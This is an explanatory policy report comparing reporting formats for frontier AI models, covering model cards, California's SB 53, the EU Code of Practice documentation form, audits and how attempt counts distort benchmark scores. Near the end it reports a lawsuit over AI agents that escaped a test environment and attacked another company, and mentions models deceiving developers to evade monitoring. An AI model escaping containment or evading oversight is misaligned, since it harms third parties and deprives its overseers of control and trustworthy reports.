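# Standardised reporting formats for frontier AI models that leave training and evaluation methods open

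## What reporting formats cover, and how presenting differs from measuring

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually release each one with a document describing its purpose, training, test results and safeguards. For years each company chose what to write and in what order. Governments and standards bodies now want more uniformity. One way to get it is a reporting format, which is a fixed set of topics, fields, units or document sections that a developer must use when describing a model. Such a format can leave the developer free to train and test as it likes, but it is much less certain that the resulting reports let anyone compare one model with another.

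Frontier models are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Lawmakers need a more precise definition and have tended to set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a comparison of eight policy frameworks by the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists several of these thresholds. The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models in its stricter class, for models "with systemic risk", from 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order of October 2023 started at 10^26, or at 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have been above the EU threshold but below the general US one. The commitments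 that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 contain no number and cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Applying a compute threshold also requires counting the training operations, which is itself a measurement.

The document itself is a model card or a system card. Strictly, a model card covers a model, while a system card covers one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat interface or a content filter. NIST, the US standards institute, kept this distinction when it planned a documentation standard in its *Extended Outline* (2025), and it left systems out because researchers have studied their documentation less. Developers use the names more loosely, and a system card commonly covers both. Any property reported in such a document, from size to assessed risk, counts as a model characteristic, but the claims differ in kind. *NeurIPS Should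 Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper proposing stricter rules for a leading machine-learning conference, separates the claim that a model reaches some percentage on a test from the claim that it is safe enough.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The harness is the software that runs it by prompting the model, connecting any tools, managing the model's memory and capping the time or the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Parts of the harness are also called the "scaffold" or "evaluation framework". Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, such as through better prompting, repeated attempts or extra training. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and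 the EU, warns that poor elicitation can understate or overstate ability. Testers may miss abilities that a model does not display under default settings, or they may tune their prompts so closely to the test questions that the score comes out too high.

### From model cards to legal duties

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. They observed that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, while machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting their results. Their model card was a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The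 worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. For models this narrow, a card mainly added a breakdown of error rates by characteristics such as age and gender.

The model card proposal gave developers considerable discretion over what to disclose. It acknowledged that the training-data section might not be possible to fill in, and it did not require companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Mitchell and her co-authors also thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading presentations of results, whether deliberate or not, so they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

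In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their models' safety tests and limitations. Eight more joined in September, and the G7 countries issued a code of conduct with similar provisions in October. These texts listed subjects to report on but gave little further detail. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared six such policies with their own list of 100 items that a developer could disclose. The policies matched ten items on average and did not specify how precisely developers had to report quantities. Partnership on AI similarly found that the eight frameworks it reviewed commonly called for documentation, but most gave little detail on its form or content.

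Legal duties followed in August 2025, when the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. The accompanying code of practice includes a documentation form. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. NIST has taken a slower, voluntary approach. In July 2026 it released draft templates for public documentation of datasets and models, and it took comments until 16 September. ANSI (2026) reports that NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard.

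Developers' reports from 2025 differed widely in what they covered. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed recent documentation and found that Google's Gemini 3 report had detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability. xAI's Grok 4.1 report concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's Llama 4 report emphasised environmental footprint and fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gave the fullest account of safety tests, including work by several outside organisations.

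### Who reads the reports

Regulators want to know whether a model falls under a rule, whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether the risks have grown since the last model. They often compare a model with a threshold. A company choosing another developer's model to build a product on looks for licence terms, input types, known limitations and performance on work like its own. Researchers follow abilities and risks across developers and over years, so they need the settings behind each figure to reproduce results and to tell a trend from a change of method. Members of the public mostly need plain statements of what a model can do to them or for them, and Mitchell and her co-authors hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek remedies.

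Few documents serve all of these readers. The AI Act requires separate technical documentation, information for downstream companies, and a public summary of the training data. Bommasani and colleagues noted that under the US executive order, only the government received what developers disclosed. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who have long experience with corporate sustainability reporting, say they think benchmark results are useful to researchers and customers but unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They may underestimate the value to policymakers, since some rules depend on what a model can do, but they are right to warn that a field one reader needs may be useless to another.

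### One ability, two scores

A shared reporting field can hide differences in how developers measured a score. In a hypothetical example, two developers have equally capable models. Each model has a 50% chance of solving each task on a benchmark per attempt, and the attempts are independent. Developer A allows one attempt per task and reports a score of 50%. Developer B allows two and counts the task as solved if either succeeds. The chance that both attempts fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so B reports 75%.

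Developers A and B can both truthfully enter their figure in a field called "score", even if A counts only first attempts and B counts a task as solved when any of k attempts succeeds. With a probability p of success on each attempt, B's figure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, A would report 50%, while B would report about 97% with five attempts. This can also change how models rank. A third developer who reports that its model solves 60% of tasks at the first attempt would appear to trail B, although its model does better on first attempts.

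Stating the number of attempts helps, but it isn't enough to work out what a model would score with a different number. The calculation above assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 50% with any number of attempts. So if a reader knows just that A scored 50% with one attempt, they can conclude only that its two-attempt score is between 50% and 75%. To narrow that range, they would need results for each task over repeated attempts.

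Published reports have the same problem. Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions. It prompted Gemini to reason step by step, but GPT-4's score came from ordinary prompting with five worked examples. Bommasani and colleagues describe this case and add that different implementations of MMLU have changed how models rank.

### Five levels of prescription

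Reporting rules differ in how much they prescribe. The table sorts them by what they leave to the developer, using the two invented models as the test case. This ordering does not come from any law or standard.

| Level | What the rule fixes | What A and B report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | The report must address a subject | "Performs well on coding tasks", from both |
| 2. Field | A named field has a unit and a precision | 50.0% and 75.0% |
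| 3. Method description | The developer must explain how it got the value | 50.0%, one attempt; 75.0%, either of two |
| 4. Counting rule | The rule says what counts towards the value | 50.0% from both, if only first attempts count; tasks and harness may still vary |
| 5. Test | The rule specifies the tasks, the harness and the scoring | 50.0% from both, on the same tasks under the same conditions |

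Requirements to cover certain topics, fill in certain fields or describe methods are presentation requirements. They specify what a developer states, where, in what unit and with what explanation, and a developer can meet them by writing down what it already knows. A requirement to run a prescribed test is a measurement requirement, because it specifies how the developer obtains the value.

Counting rules fall on the disputed boundary between presenting and measuring, as the example shows. If a rule counts only first attempts and B has logged every attempt, B can drop the second ones and recompute its score in minutes, so the rule affects only presentation. If the rule counts a success on either of two attempts, A has to test again. Similarly, a rule that counts abandoned training runs towards training compute requires a little arithmetic from a developer that recorded them, but new record-keeping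 from one that did not. Whether a counting rule affects method therefore depends partly on the developer's records. The International Network's guidance, though not written with this question in mind, also puts attempts in both categories, mentioning their number among the settings that shape a model's answers and the way testers combine them among the choices about scoring.

Templates can be less prescriptive than they look. NIST defines a field as an entry in a structured template that describes some characteristic, and its 2025 outline has eight fields for a model: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Developers should provide all eight, but they may supply any subset of the items listed within each, so most of the fields are in effect topics to cover. The outline is meant to make documents comparable, and it leaves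 much of the guidance on how to specify each element to future work.

How binding a rule is and how much it specifies are separate questions. A statute can require a company only to address a topic, while a voluntary protocol can specify every prompt in a test. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and NIST asked its reviewers which of the two its templates should be.

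### Three things a reader may want to compare

The simplest way to compare developers is to check whether each one disclosed anything on a given topic. This requires only a common list of topics, and outsiders can do it. Academic researchers used this approach in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100 in 2023. *AI Transparency Atlas* checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in over 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

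A reader may also want to compare what the developers did, such as how many attempts they allowed, which tools they connected, and whether they switched off safeguards for the test. This requires reports that describe the methods truthfully. An outsider can provide an attestation, which confirms that a report truthfully describes what the developer did but doesn't judge whether it was the right thing to do. An honest outsider could therefore sign the reports of both A and B.

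Buyers and regulators usually hope to learn how the models themselves differ. A format can deliver complete disclosure without showing this, as with the scores of 50% and 75%. This is easy to miss because "comparability" has more than one meaning. Allison-Hope and Wallace use it for standard topics and formats, and use "consistency" for uniform methods from year to year. By that usage, A and B have filed comparable reports. Judging models requires a stricter sense of comparability, the degree to which a difference between two reports reflects a difference between the models rather than a difference in how their developers measured them. The 25-point gap between A and B reflects no difference between the models.

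Running the same test under identical conditions can also mislead. The International Network advises that scoring criteria should always match across models, but it is much more cautious about keeping prompts and settings the same. Testers should hold a prompt constant if they want to know whether it works better with one model than with another. To find out what each model is capable of, they may need to adapt the conditions to each one, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of its ability.

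## The case for disclosure without a common form

If testers sometimes have to adapt a test to the model, a law that prescribes the test may produce worse evidence than one that doesn't. Some developers and policy researchers therefore want the law to require little more than that each company explain publicly how it tests its models and manages their risks. Companies would face penalties for lying about this but would choose the tests, the units and the layout of the report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a law of this kind in July 2025, and in September 2025 California enacted one with many of the same provisions.

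### Why leave the form open

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is barely two pages long. It would make each covered company publish a "secure development framework" explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This document would have to name the models it covers, describe the company's standards, tests and safeguards, explain how the company may revise it, and identify a responsible officer. With each new model, the company would also publish a system card summarising its tests, results and safeguards. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details if it noted and justified each omission. Lying about compliance would be illegal, although companies would get 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal specifies no test, unit or score. Most of its items are at the first of the five levels, a topic to address. Only the duties to describe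 or summarise tests come close to the third, a description of method.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which introduced the proposal, argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It gives no data for that estimate, but a bill can take months to come into force. California's SB 53 dates from January 2025. The governor signed it at the end of September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A test named in the first draft would have been almost a year old before any developer had to run it.

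The speed of change is a good reason to leave out common tests, especially tests written into a statute. The argument is weaker against tests that an agency can replace as they age, and it barely applies to lower levels of prescription, such as common fields. A field for the number of attempts per task, for example, stays useful after the benchmark beside it has become too easy.

Frontier developers also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting California's law into practice. The report describes the law as trusting those companies to design their own risk management. It places this approach in the context of what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society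 exposed to serious harm.

A reporting requirement can entrench a poor test. Suppose a law made every developer report a score on one multiple-choice test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Developers would hire staff and build software around that test, and they would have a reason to prepare their models for it. Researchers might later find that the answers predicted little about how much practical help a model could give in a laboratory. Until the legislature acted, developers would still have to run the test, and many readers would still treat the score as the official measure of danger.

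Supporters expect disclosure to supply the evidence for better rules later. Anthropic argues that published frameworks and system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, likewise presented SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Variety in testing methods can help produce this evidence. If a developer that gives its testers tools and several attempts at each task finds a dangerous ability, and one that provides neither finds none, regulators learn something about which practice to require, provided both reports describe the testing in enough detail. Two short summaries concluding "acceptable risk" would teach them almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on detailed descriptions of method, which an open form allows but does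 not guarantee.

Many supporters of open disclosure see it as a first stage. Anthropic called its 2025 proposal an interim step while industry, governments and academics work out agreed standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of three state laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Anthropic has a stake in its proposal, since the law would cover it and the framework resembles, by its own account, a policy it already had. That doesn't refute its arguments, but it is a reason to want better support for the claim about months.

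*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave the approach its slogan, "trust but verify". A working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar published the report in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The report supports leaving methods to developers, but it also calls for independent verification of what they claim. The working group wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

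Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, repeats the call for a published safety framework and system cards, and adds a good deal to it:

- a public risk report at least every six months, covering all the models a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- yearly certification to a government agency that the developer has complied with its own framework;
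- regular review by at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment;
- some way for government to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, for which it sets out several options.

The 2026 document still leaves the choice of tests to the developer, but it sets an unusual standard for the risk reports: a reader with only the public version should reach an overall conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information. This specifies how informative a report must be without prescribing its form. Nobody outside the company can tell from the public version alone whether a report meets the standard, which is one reason the independent evaluator would also receive the unredacted text.

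### What California's statute asks for

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework on how they handle catastrophic risk and must comply with it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the law could have prescribed a common form for this report. The table sorts each item by the five levels of prescription, based on the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws.

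| Item in the transparency report | Who must supply it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | 2 (field) |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | 2 |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | 2 |
| Languages supported | Every frontier developer | 2, with no rule on what counts as support |
| Types of output supported | Every frontier developer | 2 |
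| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | 1 (topic) |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer | 1 |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large developers | 1, and 3 (method) if the summary is detailed |
| Summary of the results | Large developers | 1, with no unit or scale |
| Summary of how far outside evaluators took part | Large developers | 1, with no scale for "how far" |
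| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | 1 |

The first five items call for short factual answers, and most leave little room for choice. But two developers can interpret "languages supported" differently. One might list the 90 languages in which its model produces readable text, and another only the 12 in which it has tested its model. Both lists would be truthful, but they would not show which model is better at Swahili.

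The items on catastrophic risk are more important but less specific. The statute defines such a risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must summarise how they assessed these risks and what they found, but they need not report the number of attempts, the tools or the harness. If the two hypothetical developers from the previous section ran a hacking benchmark, A could report 50% and B 75% for equally capable models, or both could leave out the figures and describe their results in words.

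SB 53 does contain one counting rule. A developer must count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications along with that of the original training run. The total determines whether a model meets the law's compute threshold for coverage, but the developer need not state the total in the transparency report.

Large developers describe their general methods in the framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties, secures unreleased models, and incorporates national and international standards. Under the last of these, companies would have to explain how they approach a future common standard, but they wouldn't have to adopt it.

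A developer may comply with the reporting duty by putting all the required information in a system card or other longer document, which spares it from publishing the same material twice. But a reader comparing two models may have to search two long documents with different headings for the same item. The statute encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them.

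Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later find out what.

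The prohibition on false statements gives these loosely specified items legal force. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The Attorney General can sue large developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but private parties cannot sue for noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

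Without a common method, it is harder to prove that a technically true statement is misleading. Suppose B reports 75% on its hacking test without mentioning the second attempt. A prosecutor would have to show that readers expected a figure for first attempts, and B could answer that no rule or settled custom required it to count that way. This prohibition probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding score, because it isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

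The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, concluded that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, simplified the disclosure requirements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of internally used models from public reports to confidential summaries. The open form was therefore partly a political compromise, as well as a considered response to fast-changing science.

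New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a November 2025 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version the legislature passed would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Those requirements govern conduct rather than reporting. The paper predates the law's enactment in December, so it is not a reliable guide to the final text. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 law-firm summary on Mondaq, the enacted version shares California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its main kinds of duty: transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes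 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026), so it offers no evidence yet on how such reports work in practice.

### The first year in California

SB 53's clearest early effect was to make voluntary documents binding. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The company wrote that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, which Mondaq describes as expressly designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. By Anthropic's account, the law changed the legal standing of its practices more than their content. It may have changed more at companies that had published less.

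Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Some of the official evidence is still to come. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incident reports it receives, and the Attorney General must summarise whistleblower reports.

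In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step and credited it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also concluded that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They list the level of detail in company frameworks among the design choices facing the state as it implements the law. The Carnegie writing group is sympathetic to the law, and includes Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and has since joined Anthropic. After a year, then, how much to prescribe was still an open question even among the law's sympathisers.

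On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in California's largest court case of the year over a frontier developer's safety practices. The suit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it missed signs that its agents had escaped. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputed this account, saying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit singled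 it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

SB 53's transparency report was poorly suited to reveal this kind of failure. A developer must publish the report when it deploys a model, and the statute doesn't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. The agents in the July attack ran on experimental versions that were being tested. Large developers must also summarise risks from internal use, but they send those summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The duty to report incidents covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack would have had to qualify as another kind of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

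The state also had trouble getting information afterwards. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, the Attorney General still lacked facts he considered basic after a year of mandatory disclosure. A fixed layout for system cards would not have supplied them either, because no outsider had access to the company's records.

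### Can anyone compare or check the reports?

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 lets outside experts criticise company practices and holds developers to their own commitments. Its central criticism is that the state has no systematic way to find out whether developers keep those commitments. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and might catch only egregious cases.

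The group also argues that the commitments can be empty. A large company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop an existing commitment by publishing a new policy. The statute largely supports this argument. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it hard to abandon a commitment quietly, as Anthropic says. But no official has to accept the justification, so a company can still abandon a commitment publicly.

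Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on whether commitments are adequate and whether companies keep them. It does not argue that reports are hard to compare, but that objection follows from the statute's wording. The law sets no unit for results and requires no particular details of method, so a reader often cannot tell whether two reports differ because the models differ, because the tests differ, or because one company wrote more. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, so two reports may reach the same verdict using different standards.

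The critics agree that a fixed standard can go stale, and they warn that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people see the need. They would let an agency adjust which framework elements and incidents companies must report, and start formal processes for setting standards. An agency with those powers could replace an outdated requirement without new legislation, which answers part of the case for an open form. It is much less certain that the agency would act within months or have enough technical staff to choose well, and on those points the argument from company expertise still has some weight.

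### Attesting to a report without fixing its methods

An auditor can compare a report with the developer's logs, prompts and internal records and confirm that it describes them truthfully, whatever methods the developer used. This gives supporters of open disclosure a good reply to the charge that nobody can check the reports. Financial auditors similarly check a company's accounts without choosing its products, although they also have common accounting rules to work from.

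Illinois has gone furthest in this direction. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Mondaq describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. The audits must be independent and annual. OpenAI endorsed the bill, so at least one leading developer has accepted audits in principle.

California has moved more slowly on frontier models. After SB 53 lost its audit requirement, Wiener predicted that such provisions could return under the next governor. Auditing came up again in the 2026 session, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. One new law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, but these audits don't check whether a frontier developer's risk report is true.

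Audits vary in thoroughness, and readers need some way to tell how thorough each one is. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from 1, a time-limited audit of a system, to 4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The scale would give audits a common form without prescribing the developer's own tests. Their audits would go beyond attestation, however, because auditors would also evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards.

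Attestation alone would not change the 25-point gap between A and B. Readers could trust each developer's account of its attempts, which would help anyone comparing what the developers did, but without a counting rule the auditor would have no basis for making the two scores comparable.

A report can be truthful even if the testing was poor. A developer might give its model poor prompts and no tools, find no dangerous ability, and report all of this accurately. An auditor who only attests to the report's accuracy would have to sign it, and would also have to sign an accurate report from a company that openly does nothing about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law asks for comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these requirements depend on prerequisites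 that the blueprint never states. Standards for judging a test seem an obvious candidate.

An auditor who checks a company's reports against its records can also miss incidents the company never detected. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. During those days, an auditor might have found that OpenAI's reports matched its incident log. To discover the attack, the auditor would have needed to test OpenAI's monitoring, which means judging whether its methods work.

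Anthropic's 2026 recommendations would have outsiders make such judgments. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the analytical rigour and redactions in the developer's risk report, and would give its own assessment of the risks. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist and worries that companies will shop for lenient ones. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best of them at random. Even then, two evaluators could reach different conclusions about similar models because they weigh the evidence differently. Evaluators would also have to keep proprietary details confidential, including a model's architecture, cost and size, so the public could learn that a qualified outsider agreed with the developer without learning these basic facts about the model.

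## The case for common fields: describing the model

A developer can state a model's architecture and size without running any tests. Facts like these suit a middle position, in which regulators set the fields, units and precision of a report but let developers train and test as they choose.

The most developed example is the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, drafted by a working group that Oliver and Bommasani led, presents the form as a user-friendly way to gather in one place information that the AI Act already requires. Bommasani also led the 2024 comparison that found existing transparency policies did not specify how precisely developers had to report quantities. The form specifies this, often down to the number of significant figures.

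Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs must document everything the form covers but may use its own layout. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta does not appear on the list. Both must still meet the Act's documentation duties in some other way.

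### The form, group by group

The table summarises the entries in the *Model Documentation Form*. "Authorities" means the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, together with the national authorities that supervise AI systems. "Companies" means firms that build the model into their own products. The word counts are recommendations.

| Group | Kind of answer and precision | Who receives it |
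|---|---|---|
| Identity and release | Names, two dates, any models this one derives from, evidence of authenticity | All, except that only authorities receive the evidence of authenticity |
| Architecture and design | Free text: 20 words on architecture, 100 on design | Architecture: all. Design: authorities |
| Size | Number of parameters to two significant figures, or one of eight ranges | Number: AI Office. Range: national authorities and companies |
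| Inputs and outputs | Ticks for text, images, audio and video, with maximum sizes | Ticks: all. Maximum sizes: chiefly companies |
| Licence and distribution | Links and lists | All, in differing detail |
| Use and integration | A link to the use policy; free text of 100 to 300 words per item | Uses: all. Technical requirements: companies |
| Training process | Free text: 400 words on the stages and methods, 200 on the reasons for them | Authorities |
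| Data | Ticks for type and origin; free text of 200 to 400 words per item; number of data points to one or two significant figures | Ticks and a description of data processing: all. The rest: authorities |
| Training compute | Operations to two significant figures, or the order of magnitude; training time in days, or one of four ranges | Finer figures: AI Office. Coarser ones: national authorities |
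| Energy | Megawatt-hours for training, and operations for a sample task in use, both to two significant figures | Authorities |

The entries that identify the model leave the least room for differing answers. California's transparency report has a single item for the release date, while the EU form has one date for a model's first release anywhere and another for its release on the EU market. Separating the two dates keeps readers from mistakenly comparing one company's worldwide launch with another's European one. The EU form also requires a developer that built its model by modifying someone else's to name the original.

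The AI Office receives a model's total number of parameters, which are the values the model learns during training. Everyone else who is entitled to the information sees only a range. One range runs from 100 billion to 500 billion, so a model with 490 billion parameters is grouped with one that has 110 billion but not with one that has 510 billion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but developers cannot report that smaller number because the figure must be the total.

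The form specifies how precisely developers must report the number of data points but lets them choose the unit. Suppose developer A reports 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training text and developer B reports 2.0 × 10^10 documents. Both have followed the instructions, but readers can't tell whose dataset is larger without knowing the average length of B's documents. If that average is 750 tokens, the two datasets are the same size.

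Training compute matters most to regulators, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A national authority sees only the order of magnitude, and the form does not specify whether to round up. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold, but a developer that rounds to the nearest power of ten would enter 10^25. The AI Office would see 9.0 × 10^24 and could tell that the model is below the threshold. Developers must also explain how they measured or estimated compute and energy while the EU has no common method of calculation.

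A developer may enter "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or cloud supplier withholds information it needs for an estimate, and it should then state what kind of information is missing. For the model's later use, it reports the computation needed for a task that it selects itself. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens.

Developers have to describe their training methods and main design choices, but the fields don't restrict which methods they use. On the five-level scale, most of the free text is at the first level (topic), the ticks and numbers are at the second (field), and the explanations attached to compute and energy reach the third (method description). The form has no field for test results, which the code handles separately for the most advanced models.

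### Who sees the answers

Companies building on a model should receive their share of the information without having to ask. If they need more to understand the model's abilities and limits, the developer must supply it within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

The authorities receive the documentation only when the AI Office requests it, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so an investigator could trace later changes.

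A developer must publish contact details for requests, but the code only encourages it to consider disclosing some or all of the remaining information to the public. This greatly limits what the common format can achieve. The AI Office could compare exact sizes and compute figures for several models, provided it can justify asking for them. A company choosing between models can compare licences, input limits and size ranges. Researchers and journalists can compare only what developers choose to disclose publicly.

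### A public template for training data

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that use open-source licences, to publish one document, a summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow a template that the Commission issued in July 2025 after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The template is therefore more binding than the form, which signatories may replace with their own layout.

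According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers all stages of training, from the first pass over large datasets to later fine-tuning. It opens with the identity of the model and the rough amount of each type of data. It then lists the sources, and it ends with the steps the developer took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. The required detail depends heavily on where the data came from:

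| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it collected itself | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, a description of the content, and a list of the main domains |
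| User data | Whether it used any, and which kinds of service supplied it |
| Data generated by AI | Names of the general-purpose models used, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A narrative description |

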